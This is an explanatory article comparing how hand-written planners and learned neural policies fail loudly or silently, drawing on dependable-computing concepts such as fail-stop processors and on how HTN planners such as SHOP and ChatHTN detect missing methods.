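# Failing loudly and failing silently in hand-written and learned agents

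## What is the claim about loud and silent failure?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Every agent encounters situations it cannot handle. In a loud failure, the agent stops with an error, refuses the task or halts, which gives a user or another program a signal to act on. In a silent failure, it delivers a wrong result or takes a wrong action without any signal that something is wrong.

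A common argument holds that authored agents fail loudly and learned policies fail silently, so users can tell where an agent's competence ends only if it is authored. An authored agent's behaviour comes from procedures, rules or models that people have written. A learned policy is a mapping from observations to actions, usually a neural network, that a training algorithm has fitted to data or reward.

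### Two agents for one delivery job

One example is the small parcel-delivery world in *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025), where trucks carry packages within a city and aeroplanes fly them between airports. A hand-written agent for this world could be a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner. It breaks a large task, such as moving a package from an address in one city to an address in another, into smaller tasks until only directly executable steps remain: load, drive, unload and fly.

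A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner stores its knowledge of how to do tasks as methods, which are rules for breaking a task into subtasks under given conditions. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) represents a method as a tuple of a head, the task it decomposes, the preconditions and the subtasks. The truck method in *ChatHTN* has three main preconditions: the package is at the starting point, the starting point and destination are in the same city, and a truck is at the starting point. If all three hold, the method breaks the task into loading the truck, driving and unloading. *SHOP2* (2011), which describes an HTN planner, likens methods to the "standard operating procedures" of a field.

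For the same job, a learned policy would take the positions of packages, trucks and planes as input, score every available command, and send the highest-scoring one to the vehicles. Training on past deliveries sets the network's weights, which contain no written condition for using a truck.

Suppose a customer wants a package sent to an island that only a ferry serves. The planner searches its methods, finds none for crossing water and returns no plan. The network still scores its commands and issues the highest-scoring one, perhaps an order to drive to the harbour and unload. The island is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a learned system was trained on and those it now receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives a starker example, in which an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge. In the test world the bridge is one cell higher or lower, so a policy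 that has only memorised the route walks into the lava.

### The argument and where it comes from

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An authored agent acts through explicit procedures, and each procedure has stated conditions of use.
2. Outside those conditions no procedure applies, and the agent reports this instead of acting.
3. A learned policy returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data.
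4. Therefore only the authored agent shows where its competence ends.

The whole argument does not seem to originate in any single work in planning research, and its two halves appear separately. For hand-written agents, Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that many cognitive architectures (general designs for an agent's memory and reasoning) store skills as rules because a rule encodes when an action can be performed separately from how to perform it. Agents in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, which choose ready-made plans from a library, work similarly. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) lists among the parts of a plan a trigger, which makes it relevant, and a context, which makes it applicable.

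The part of the claim about learned agents is easier to find in the literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p*. According to the paper, the model should often perform well on p* and should also detect when it is performing badly. An agent that can't detect this might overload a power grid because it has confidently misclassified a region as short of power. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, wrote that classifiers "often fail silently", and reported that a network trained on handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 91% to its chosen digit when the input was random noise. A letter in Communications of the ACM quotes warnings from Ted Lewis and Peter Denning in 2018 and from David Parnas in 2019 that networks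 respond poorly to inputs unlike their training data. These warnings are more about the poor responses than about the lack of a signal that something has gone wrong.

A few works compare the two kinds of system. *Learning to Recover from Plan Execution Errors during Robot Manipulation* (2024) contrasts symbolic planners, which compare the intended state with the actual one, with neural policies, which prescribe an action for whatever state the robot meets. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) comes closest to the full contrast. It opens by saying that well-designed software would ideally issue warnings, while machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", but it compares them with software in general, not with planners.

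### Partial and total functions

The contrast is based on the mathematical distinction between total and partial functions. A total function has an output for every input in a given set, while a partial function is undefined for some of them, as division is when the divisor is zero.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues define actions and methods so that both can return the empty symbol ∅, meaning "not applicable". An action a maps a state to a new state or to ∅. A method m maps a state and a task to a sequence of subtasks or to ∅. A typical neural policy has no equivalent of ∅. Its last layer turns scores into probabilities that sum to one, so it can compute a most probable command for any input of the right shape.

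Yet a gap in a function does not by itself produce an error. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives the formal rules by which an interpreter runs AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. Under these rules, if an event occurs and no plan is applicable, the interpreter discards the event and the agent carries on. (In practice a plan-failure mechanism normally takes over, but the formal rules omit it for clarity.) Laird describes a similar contrast between two architectures. In Soar, missing procedural knowledge produces an impasse, which explicitly records what went wrong: no action was proposed, several were proposed and nothing favoured one of them, or the agent chose one without knowing how to apply it. ACT-R reports no status for the retrieval of its rules. The second premise therefore combines the claim that written conditions make the agent's function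 partial with the claim that the agent reports an error when it reaches a gap. The latter is true only if somebody builds the interpreter to do so.

### Where the agent acts and where it succeeds

The conclusion is about competence, but the premises are only about conditions and actions, so two definitions are needed to separate them. The applicability region is the set of situations in which the agent will attempt the task. The competence region is the set of situations in which its attempt would succeed. When the agent refuses, the situation still counts as within the competence region if the agent would have succeeded by ignoring the unmet condition and running the procedure anyway. If it has no procedure to run, the situation is outside the competence region.

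| | Attempt would succeed | Attempt would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent attempts the task** | Success | Silent failure |
| **Agent stops** | Needless refusal | Correct refusal |

The table is for an agent that makes no further checks once it has started. A check during execution could turn some of the silent failures into loud ones.

The argument also requires that the two regions roughly coincide, which the form of a method does not guarantee. If the person who writes the truck method leaves out the truck's weight limit, the planner will send out loads the truck cannot carry. The same-city condition can err in the other direction, by ruling out a delivery to a depot one street beyond the city limits that a truck could easily reach.

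Hand-written systems have a record of such mismatches. In *Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*, Dazeley and Kang (2004) write that knowledge-based systems, whose rules come from human experts, sometimes draw "ridiculous conclusions" because their knowledge is incomplete. They added a separate component to predict when a case lies outside the system's current knowledge and warn the user. This component was needed because unmet conditions did not reliably show where that knowledge ended. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) describes the expert systems of the 1980s as brittle because, just beyond their expertise, they failed to produce reasonable outcomes and often produced none at all. It finds systems trained on large amounts of data equally brittle.

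The third premise also has a gap. A designer can add a rejection threshold to a learned policy, so that it acts only when its top probability exceeds some value and otherwise hands the task to a person. This makes the combined system a partial function. The threshold can help catch errors because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found, wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs tend to have lower top probabilities than correct answers, even though the raw probabilities are misleading as measures of confidence. A designer can also make an authored agent total. Soar, for instance, lets a programmer mark an action as a default for use when there are no others, and an agent with a default for every situation always has an action available.

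Learned behaviour can also be transparent and conditional. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) presents a procedure that learns a hierarchical planner's methods, because having to write a complete and correct set by hand is a major obstacle to using such planners. In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) learn symbolic policies from sampled plans, and they count it as a strength of this line of work that people can understand the policies and show that they are correct. Whether an agent can decline to act is therefore a separate question from who or what produced its behaviour.

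### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that both delivery agents face the same 1,000 tasks. The hand-written agent refuses 300, including 60 it could have done, and attempts the other 700, of which 70 fail unnoticed. The learned agent attempts all 1,000, of which 150 fail unnoticed.

| Outcome | Authored agent | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 630 | 850 |
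| Silent failure | 70 | 150 |
| Correct refusal | 240 | 0 |
| Needless refusal | 60 | 0 |

The authored agent's competence region contains 690 of the tasks (630 it completes and 60 it needlessly refuses), which leaves 310 outside it. The agent signals on 240 of those 310, or 77%, while the learned policy signals on none of its 150 failures. To that extent, the argument fits the example. But the authored agent draws its boundary in the wrong place for 130 tasks, the 70 silent failures and the 60 needless refusals, and a user looking at its 700 apparent successes cannot tell which 70 are failures. It also completes 220 fewer deliveries than the learned policy. Which record is preferable depends on how harmful a misdelivered parcel is compared with an undelivered one.

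The comparison changes if the learned policy refuses the 300 tasks on which its confidence is lowest. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, those refusals would include about 45 of the policy's 150 failures, leaving 105 silent ones. If they included 80, the policy would have 630 successes and 70 silent failures on 700 attempts, the same as the authored agent. A fairly poor confidence score would be enough to achieve this. But only 80 of the policy's 300 refusals (27%) would be correct, against 240 of 300 (80%) for the authored agent, so the authored agent's refusals would be a much better guide to what it cannot do.

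Real comparisons rarely have data for all four cells. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a planner-based system and direct learned policies on simulated household tasks. In the ALFWorld simulator, the planner-based system failed 4.5% of tasks because its picture of the scene was wrong or incomplete, and another 1.0% despite having a usable picture. Policies in which a Qwen language model chose the actions directly failed far more often: 39.8% of tasks ended with an action that could not have its intended effect, and a further 48.8% stopped short of the goal. The study sorts failures by cause, not by whether the agent gave a signal, so these figures don't show which system failed more loudly. They do show that a hand-written agent's conditions are vulnerable to errors in its picture of the world. A planner tests preconditions against that picture, so a missed or misplaced object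 can make a condition appear to hold when it does not.

### Visible, signalled, and signalled in time

Writers do not always mean the same thing by "silent" failure. It is easy to confuse whether a bystander can see the failure, whether the agent signals it, and whether the agent signals it before any harm is done.

If an agent leaves a parcel at the wrong house, the resident can see the mistake even if the agent has logged a successful delivery. In software work, mistakes are visible in a more useful way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that coding agents overlook their mistakes in their own reasoning in 76% of cases but still solve the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error trace exposes the mistake. This signal comes from the environment, so an agent that overlooked as many mistakes would do worse in a setting without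 tests. Conversely, a monitor can report nothing while the application it monitors is having problems, which *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) calls differential observability, an idea borrowed from cloud computing.

For an agent to signal a failure, it must send a signal and someone must receive it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a fault loud if a software tool gives the agent an error message, and quiet if the tool returns a well-formed but wrong value. This definition covers what the agent receives, but not whether the agent passes anything on to its user. In research on classifiers, a silent failure is usually a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, as defined in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023). *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) measures the rate of silent failure as the share of all errors made with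 a confidence of at least 0.8, so an error with a confidence of 0.6 is not silent. Calling it not silent is fair if a low score sends the case to a doctor or stops the machine, but not if the score only goes into a log that nobody reads, because the user then receives no signal.

Timing matters most for agents that act in the world. The delivery planner that lacks a method for the ferry stops before any truck has moved. Once a plan is under way, a warning may come too late. *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (2023) describes an agent that keeps simulating the rest of its plan from the current state, checking each action's preconditions in turn. If the simulation predicts a failure beyond the actions the agent has already committed to, the agent searches for another plan. If the failure falls within those actions, the agent can foresee it but can't prevent it.

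## What do fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast mean in dependable computing?

A gap in an agent's rules produces an error only if someone built the interpreter to report one. Engineers faced the same problem much earlier in computer hardware, where a damaged processor can keep computing and pass wrong results to other machines. Dependable computing, the field that studies such problems, has names for the ways a component can fail and methods for limiting the harm.

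Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a short circuit or a programmer's mistake. An error is the part of the system's state that the fault has made wrong, such as an incorrect number in memory. A failure occurs when the error reaches the user and the service is no longer correct. A check between the error and the failure can catch the incorrect number before anyone acts on it.

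### Three ways to stop

Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) defines a fail-stop processor by three properties. It halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see. Any other processor can detect that it has failed and halted. Part of its storage, called stable storage, survives every failure and stays readable by the others, so one of them can continue the interrupted task. The first property allows the processor to compute a wrong value internally, as long as it halts before other processors can see it.

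A fail-silent component delivers either correct output or none, and it does not have to tell anyone that it has stopped. The term is associated with Delta-4, a European research project on fault-tolerant distributed systems. Avižienis and his co-authors treat "fail-silent" as another name for "fail-halt" and apply it to systems whose failures are, "to an acceptable extent", only halts, so being fail-silent is a matter of degree.

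Fail-fast emphasizes early detection. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes the practice at Tandem Computers, which sold fault-tolerant machines. A fail-fast program either works correctly or detects the fault, signals a failure and stops. Programmers write checks on the program's inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures so that errors are found early and have less time to spread.

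| Term | What the component does when it fails | How others find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Halts before a wrong result becomes visible | They can look up its status and read its stable storage |
| Fail-silent | Sends nothing | They notice that an expected message is missing |
| Fail-fast | Detects the fault early, signals and stops | They receive the signal |

Engineers sometimes use these terms interchangeably, and Schneider gives "fail-fast" as Tandem's word for fail-stop, but the differences matter in practice. Suppose a computer that plans delivery routes develops a memory fault. If it is fail-stop, a second computer can detect that it has halted, read the list of remaining parcels and carry on. If it is only fail-silent, the depot receives no route and can't tell whether the computer has halted or is just slow, so it has to decide how long to wait.

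Gray addresses this ambiguity by having each module regularly send an "I AM ALIVE" message or reset a timer that raises an alarm when it runs out. A missing message then signals a possible failure. But Schneider points out that time limits work only if the processors' clocks agree. Otherwise, two processors may disagree about whether a third has halted, which can be disastrous if it is still running.

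### Two opposite meanings of "silent"

The word "silent" has nearly opposite meanings in dependable computing and machine learning. A fail-silent computer is safe because it sends nothing when it can't send a correct output. A classifier that "fails silently", in Hendrycks and Gimpel's phrase, gives a wrong answer without any warning.

Dependable computing also uses "silent failure" inconsistently. In the field's standard taxonomy, it means a complete absence of service. In *On the Soundness of Silence*, van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum (2014) use it for faults that change a program's visible behaviour without any report to the user. Similarly, hardware engineers call it silent data corruption when a processor produces wrong output and nothing detects it. These last two uses match the meaning of silent failure in the argument about agents.

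The terms "signalled" and "unsignalled" failure are less ambiguous. A failure is signalled if a detection mechanism detects that the service is no longer correct and warns the user, and unsignalled if no warning arrives. The mechanism can also miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and an agent that stops because of a false alarm has refused needlessly.

A program can also halt without signalling that it has. If the program behind a depot's tracking display stops, the screen may go on showing each truck's last position, and a dispatcher could mistake the old positions for current ones.

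### What a client must do about each class of failure

A client is any person or program that uses a component, and the protection it needs depends on how the component can fail. Engineers commonly distinguish four classes of failure.

| Failure class | What the component may do | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stop and send nothing more | A time limit and a spare component |
| Omission | Lose some requests or replies | Repeated requests, labelled so that the component does not carry out the same one twice |
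| Timing | Send a correct reply too early or too late | Deadlines, and clocks accurate enough to enforce them |
| Arbitrary, or Byzantine | Send anything, including different answers to different clients | Several replicas that fail independently, and a vote |

The classes are nested. A component that crashes omits every reply from some moment onwards, and an omitted reply is one that never arrives. Arbitrary failures include all of these and wrong answers. A client that can tolerate arbitrary failures can therefore tolerate the others, but it may have more protection than it needs. Fail-stop is even easier to handle than a crash, because the client doesn't have to guess whether the component has halted.

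A service needs fewer replicas, which are copies running on separate machines, if those machines are fail-stop. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) compares the numbers needed to survive t failures. If the machines are fail-stop, t + 1 replicas are enough, because at least one machine is still running and every answer that arrives is correct. If they can fail arbitrarily, the service needs 2t + 1 replicas, so that correct answers still form a majority. Surviving two failures therefore takes three fail-stop machines or five that can fail arbitrarily.

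Schneider considers the fail-stop assumption good enough for most applications. But he recommends that life-critical systems tolerate arbitrary failures, because a design that assumes faulty parts will behave in a certain way may fail when they do not.

John von Neumann calculated that a machine made of unreliable parts would need a redundancy of 20,000 to run for 100 years between failures, but by 1985 commercial systems achieved very high availability with a redundancy of two. Gray attributes the difference mainly to modular design, although von Neumann also assumed much less reliable parts. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine, whereas in a modular system a fail-fast module stops and a spare takes over.

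### Building a fail-stop processor from ordinary ones

Schneider writes that most real processors are not good approximations of fail-stop processors. His 1984 design approximates one with ordinary processors, which may fail in any way. He calls the result a k-fail-stop processor because it behaves like a fail-stop processor unless more than k of its components fail.

The design runs k + 1 copies of the program, each on its own processor. Another 2k + 1 processes, also on separate processors, each keep a copy of the stable storage. For k = 1, that means two program copies and three storage processes.

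1. The program copies run in step, with synchronised clocks. As long as they are healthy, they issue the same requests at the same times.
2. When the program needs to save a result, every copy sends a write request to all the storage processes. The requests travel through a Byzantine agreement protocol, a procedure which ensures that all healthy storage processes receive the same request even if a faulty sender tries to tell them different things.
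3. Each storage process waits long enough for the requests of all healthy copies to arrive. It then checks that it has exactly one request from each program copy and that all the requests are identical.
4. If they are, it saves the value.
5. If one is missing or different, it sets a variable called "failed" to true, stops accepting changes and orders the program copies to halt. A healthy copy obeys once k + 1 storage processes have sent the order, so k faulty ones can't shut it down by themselves.
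6. Other processors read the "failed" variable to find out whether the processor has halted. They accept a stored value only if at least k + 1 storage processes report it.

The comparison happens only when the program writes to stable storage, because that is the only place other processors can see its results. A broken copy of the program may keep computing after the order to halt, but this does no harm because the storage no longer accepts its results.

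The program needs only enough copies to detect a fault. With k + 1 copies and at most k failures, at least one copy is healthy, so a wrong request from a faulty copy always differs from a healthy copy's request. The difference shows that there is a fault but not which copy is right. The storage has to keep working after the fault, so it needs 2k + 1 copies to have a correct majority after k failures.

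Failing loudly in this way requires extra computers. An application that needs ten processors and must survive one failure requires eleven fail-stop processors, including one spare. These would take 55 computers if every program copy and storage process had its own, but only 25 if three computers can hold the storage for all eleven processors. Schneider compares this with running every program in triplicate and taking a majority vote, which would take 30 computers. Voting lets work continue without interruption, whereas a fail-stop system loses time when it moves a task to another processor.

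Schneider's design also causes needless stops, because when one program copy fails, the healthy copies running alongside it halt as well. He proposes running diagnostic tests on all of them and returning those that pass to service. Even so, he suggests that the design may be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications. Tandem's hardware was cheaper because its designers relied on data about how components usually fail, while Schneider made no assumption about how they fail.

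The result is still an approximation, because enough failures can disable all the checks in any finite set of machines. If both program copies in the k = 1 design fail and send the same wrong value, the storage processes will save it, because they only check whether the copies agree and don't compute the right answer themselves.

### How often the checks work

No real system fails loudly every time, so engineers measure its detection coverage, which is the share of faults that its checks catch. Avižienis and colleagues trace the underlying concept of coverage to work on reliability models by Bouricius, Carter and another Schneider in 1969. Engineers can estimate detection coverage by modelling or by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults and observing what the system does. The invented delivery planner signalled on 77% of the tasks beyond its competence, which is a similar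 measure applied to gaps in competence instead of hardware faults.

Tandem's approach worked very well against broken hardware in the field. Gray analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 systems and estimated that they had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults. Fewer than one in a thousand interrupted the service. After he removed new products with recurring problems and failures of discs that had no duplicate, 107 system failures remained. Hardware caused only 18% of these, while system administration caused 42% and software 25%. Customers reported only about half of all failures, by his estimate, and were especially likely to leave out their own mistakes, so people may have caused a larger share.

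Results for software are less reassuring. In 650 test runs of the Postgres database, researchers activated 13 types of fault, from flipped bits in memory to common programming mistakes. Although they had set the database to halt at any warning, it wrote incorrect data to disk before halting in 7% of runs. Transactions, which let a database undo unfinished changes after a crash, reduced this to 2%. The researchers checked only the disk, so a wrong answer on a user's screen would not have counted. The improvement also depended on being able to undo the damage, and a delivery agent that detects its mistake after a truck has left can't undo the journey in the same way.

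Any such percentage depends on which faults go into the denominator. In another experiment, engineers injected 51,630 faults into an emulated OpenSPARC processor while detectors monitored its software for symptoms. Of these, 62.56% had no effect and 0.79% caused silent data corruption. Excluding the harmless faults raises the silent share to about 2.1%. This second figure is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how often a fault that matters will go unnoticed.

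Fault-injection experiments can also miss silent failures. Van der Kouwe and colleagues object that traditional studies count only obvious failures, such as crashes and incorrect test results. Their method runs a program with and without an injected fault and compares its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. It then identifies differences that change the program's visible behaviour without any report to the user. These silent failures had a relevant impact across several programs, in line with data from real use. The researchers warn that ignoring them can make fault-injection results unsound, and an experiment that overlooks them will make a system's checks look better than they are.

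Silent data corruption also happens outside the laboratory. Operators of large data centres have found individual processors that seem healthy but return wrong results for particular calculations. These processors neither crash nor report an error, so only a check on the results can expose them.

### Errors that every copy shares

Comparing replicas works because hardware usually breaks in one machine at a time, but a design error is in every copy. If two computers run the delivery planner whose truck method lacks a weight limit, both will overload the truck in the same way, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Two copies of one neural network will likewise produce the same bad command for an unfamiliar input. Even when the copies do detect a problem, a shared design error can disable the backup too. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its two identical guidance units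 shut down because of the same software error.

Retrying can get past some design errors. Gray suspected that most faults in mature software appear only in rare circumstances, such as an unusual sequence of events, and disappear when the program restarts and tries again. He examined the error logs of a spooler, a program that manages queues of output, on several dozen systems. When one of its processes detected a fault and stopped, a partner process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the partner.

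This is good evidence that recovery works after a loud failure, but it doesn't show how often failures are loud. The log contained only faults that a process had detected, so it would omit any operation that quietly gave a wrong result. Gaps in an agent's competence also don't usually resemble the faults that vanished on the second attempt. A planner with no method for crossing water will still lack one after a restart, and a planner that doesn't represent the truck's weight limit will overload it again.

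Avižienis and his co-authors recommend replicas with separate designs to guard against design errors that recur every time. They quote Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that independent computers (then people who did calculations) provide a check on errors, and that this check is "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods". In the modern version, N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently. This is expensive, and separate teams tend to make similar mistakes, so their programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

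Separate teams also usually work from the same specification. As Avižienis and colleagues note, a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. If the specification leaves out the trucks' weight limit, the teams' planners may all overload the truck. A planner's domain model can contain the same sort of shared error, since the planner uses the model both to make the plan and to check it.

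The analogy with hardware therefore supports only part of the claim about authored agents. Written preconditions resemble the checks in a fail-fast program, and they can make an agent stop before it does harm. But they cover only the problems their author anticipated. To catch others, a check needs information from outside the planner's model. For example, a weighbridge at the depot gate would detect the overloaded truck because it weighs the truck itself.

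## How does a hierarchical planner find that it has no applicable method?

A hierarchical planner detects a gap in its methods when it searches through them and finds none that works. The usual search procedure comes from SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, which Nau, Cao and colleagues presented in *SHOP* (1999). SHOP plans tasks in the order the agent will carry them out, so at every point it has a predicted state of the world to test preconditions against.

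### The search, step by step

The planner starts with a list of tasks, a description of the current state and an empty plan. The procedure below omits the additions that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues make for ChatHTN.

1. If the task list is empty, return the plan.
2. Otherwise, take the first task. If it is primitive, meaning that the agent can carry it out directly, check the preconditions of its action. If they hold, add the action to the plan, update the predicted state and return to step 1 with the remaining tasks. If they do not hold, return the empty set, ∅.
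3. If the task is compound, meaning that it needs breaking down, go through its methods in turn. When a method's preconditions hold, put its subtasks at the front of the task list and run the whole procedure on the new list.
4. If that run returns a plan, return it. If it returns ∅, backtrack: discard the subtasks, go back to the earlier state and try the next method.
5. When no methods are left, return ∅.

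In the example from the ChatHTN work, a package has to travel between two cities. The planner breaks the delivery into a truck journey to the first airport, a flight, and a truck journey from the second airport. Once it has planned the first truck journey, its predicted state has the package at the first airport. The next task is planeTransport. The planner has no way to decompose it, so it stops before planning the second truck journey.

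The planner then backtracks, trying any other way of getting the package to the airport and any other method for the whole delivery. If they all fail, it returns ∅ for the request. This result doesn't identify planeTransport as the task with no applicable method.

A program that calls the planner must also distinguish ∅ from an empty plan, which means that the package is already at its destination and the agent has nothing to do. Nau (1998), in *SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner)*, explains that the main planning function in early versions of SHOP returned its plans only if the user had turned off printed output. By default it printed the plans on the screen and returned nil, the empty list in Lisp, whether or not it had found any. A program that relied on the returned value therefore could not detect a failure that a person reading the screen could see.

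### Four causes of an empty result

Even when ∅ reliably means that the planner found no plan, it doesn't indicate why. The failure has at least four possible causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing method | A plane is waiting, but nobody has written a method for air transport | Write the method |
| Precondition false at the moment | The only method needs a truck in the city, and every truck is away | Wait and try again |
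| Impossible task | The destination has neither a road nor an airport | Tell the customer |
| Search cut short | A plan exists, but it costs more than the user's limit | Raise the limit |

The *SHOP3 Manual*, which documents a later version of the planner, describes how a search limit can keep the planner from returning a plan that exists. If a user sets a limit on a plan's cost, the planner returns nothing when every plan exceeds it. If the user also asks for the shallowest plan (the one with the fewest levels of search), the planner may return nothing even though a deeper plan would meet the cost limit. The planner can also miss a plan if a time limit expires before it has found one.

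These causes matter for the claim that authored agents show where their competence ends, because a planner that stops at a cost limit may still be able to do the task. An engineer who took every empty result as evidence that the planner lacked competence would underestimate what it can do, and she might write new methods when it only needed a higher cost limit.

The planner has more information while it is searching. When a problem does not solve as expected, the manual recommends turning on a trace of the tasks, rerunning the planner and looking for the first point at which it backtracks. The user then traces the methods, and finally the individual precondition checks. According to the manual, this finds the vast majority of bugs in planning domains. However, the user has to know the domain, because planners also backtrack on the way to good plans. A trace can show whether a method was missing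 or had a false precondition, but not that a task is impossible, since a method nobody has thought of might still achieve it.

### When the planner never answers

Sometimes a planner doesn't return ∅ because its search never ends. This can happen when methods are recursive. For example, a method for searching a disaster area might scan one location and then call the task of searching the area again. If the recursion makes no progress, a depth-first search can continue forever, because it follows one line of decomposition as far as it goes before trying another. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues point out that SHOP can get stuck like this even when a different method would have led to a solution.

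An alternative to depth-first search is iterative deepening, in which the planner searches to a depth of one, then two, and so on. Nau notes that this stops on some problems where depth-first search does not. But as he describes it, the planner keeps increasing the depth until it finds a plan, so it would never stop on a problem that has none.

Geier and Bercher show in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that plan existence in hierarchical planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every problem, whether a plan exists. They adapt an earlier proof by Erol and colleagues that uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols until only letters remain. Methods can imitate these rules because a method also replaces one item with a sequence of others.

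The proof turns any two grammars into a planning problem. The planner must expand the starting symbols of both, so that each grammar produces a word. Preconditions ensure that after the first grammar produces a letter, the second must produce the same letter before the first can produce another. The last action in the plan requires every letter to have been matched. A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars can produce the same word, and a standard result in computer science is that no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars.

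A planner that works through the possible decompositions in a systematic order will eventually find a plan if there is one. But it cannot always establish that there is none, and the argument about authored agents depends on that negative answer.

Restrictions on the methods can make it decidable whether a plan exists, for instance if no method leads back to its own task, or if every list of tasks has a fixed order. SHOP's methods list their tasks in a fixed order, so some algorithm could always give an answer for a world described by a finite set of true-or-false facts. However, SHOP uses a depth-first search, which can still loop forever without giving one.

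Geier and Bercher's solution is to let the planner insert actions that no method includes. This makes plan existence decidable without restricting the methods. The planner could also, for example, add a drive that brings a distant truck to the package. But it would still be stuck at planeTransport, because inserting actions does not supply a method for a compound task that has none.

In practice, engineers add a time limit or a check for loops. Either can turn an endless search into an empty result, but the user then has to work out whether the planner found no plan or just ran out of time.

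### Default methods

A programmer can also accidentally remove the signal that no method applies. In SHOP, an empty list of preconditions always counts as true, so a method without preconditions applies whenever its task comes up. SHOP also lets one method contain several pairs of conditions and subtasks. It uses the first pair whose conditions hold, so a final pair with no conditions works like an "else" branch.

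Suppose the delivery planner has such a default for planeTransport, which does nothing. When the planner reaches the flight and finds no better option, it drops the task and moves on. The second truck journey would probably fail, because the package is still in the first city. But if the flight were the last task on the list, the planner would return a plan that looks successful but leaves the package at the wrong airport.

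Georgievski and Aiello (2015), in *HTN planning*, explain that some planners need methods that do nothing to end a recursion, as when an agent has rescued the last survivor. These methods are dangerous when they have no condition. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* describes a safer version, called a termination method, which applies only if the task's intended effects already hold. For the task of checking a location for survivors, the condition is that no survivors remain there.

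A default method can also preserve the failure signal if it passes the task to a dispatcher. The user then learns that no other method applied, even though the planner technically always has an applicable method.

### Gaps that an agent can respond to

In other designs, the agent can handle a gap while it is running. De Silva's *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* describes this for CAN, a language for programming BDI agents. When an agent has to achieve a goal, it first collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the goal, and then looks for one whose context condition holds. If there are no relevant plans, the agent's program can't take another step, which counts as a failure. CAN also has a recovery construct that lets the agent try another program if the first one fails.

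Collecting relevant plans first separates two of the causes that SHOP's ∅ combines. If the collection is empty, nobody has written a procedure for the goal. If it contains plans but none of their conditions hold, the agent has a procedure that it can't use at the moment. For the second case, CAN offers goals with explicit success and failure conditions. If the agent's current plan gets stuck, it can return to its original collection and start again with a plan that can now run. This helps when a delivery is waiting for a truck to return, but not when a parcel needs a ferry. Unless the failure condition becomes true, the agent may keep the goal indefinitely without telling anyone.

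AgentSpeak's formal rules, by contrast, discard an event that has no applicable plan, so plans that fail loudly in the other language could fail silently in AgentSpeak.

A BDI agent also tends to discover gaps later than a planner, because it acts while it is still breaking down its goals. It might drive the package to the airport before finding that it has no plan for the flight. De Silva notes that looking ahead is sometimes necessary, for instance when actions are irreversible or use up important resources. CANPlan, an extension of CAN, lets a programmer mark parts of a program that the agent should begin only after finding a complete decomposition.

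Soar records more about the gap, because each impasse shows which kind of knowledge was missing. If an agent has decided to fly the package but has no rules for doing so, like the planner at planeTransport, the impasse records that the agent lacks the knowledge to carry out its chosen action. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate subproblem in which the agent can apply other knowledge, such as planning from basic actions. If this works, a learning mechanism called chunking turns the result into a new rule, so that the agent can avoid the same impasse next time. The impasse is internal to the agent, so a user finds out about it only if a programmer has arranged for the agent to report it.

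### Filling the gap with a language model

ChatHTN handles gaps in a similar way, but gets the missing knowledge from a language model. When the ordinary procedure would return ∅ for a compound task, ChatHTN prompts ChatGPT to break the task down, giving it the task, its preconditions and intended effects, the current state and the available actions. A second prompt tells ChatGPT to translate its answer into the exact names of those actions. The developers found that two smaller requests worked better than one large one. ChatHTN then puts the resulting actions at the front of its task list and returns to ordinary planning.

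According to its description, the system calls ChatGPT when no method applies, but the algorithm also calls it when methods apply and all of them lead to dead ends. Because ∅ is ambiguous, the planner can't distinguish a missing method from an impossible task when the search fails, so it sends both to the language model.

The language model will usually propose something in either case, so ChatHTN has to check its proposals. The planner already tests each action's preconditions, which catches a suggestion to unload a plane that is somewhere else. But an executable sequence can still fail to accomplish the task. If ChatGPT proposed loading the package and flying to the second airport but left out the unloading, every action would pass its check and the package would stay on the plane.

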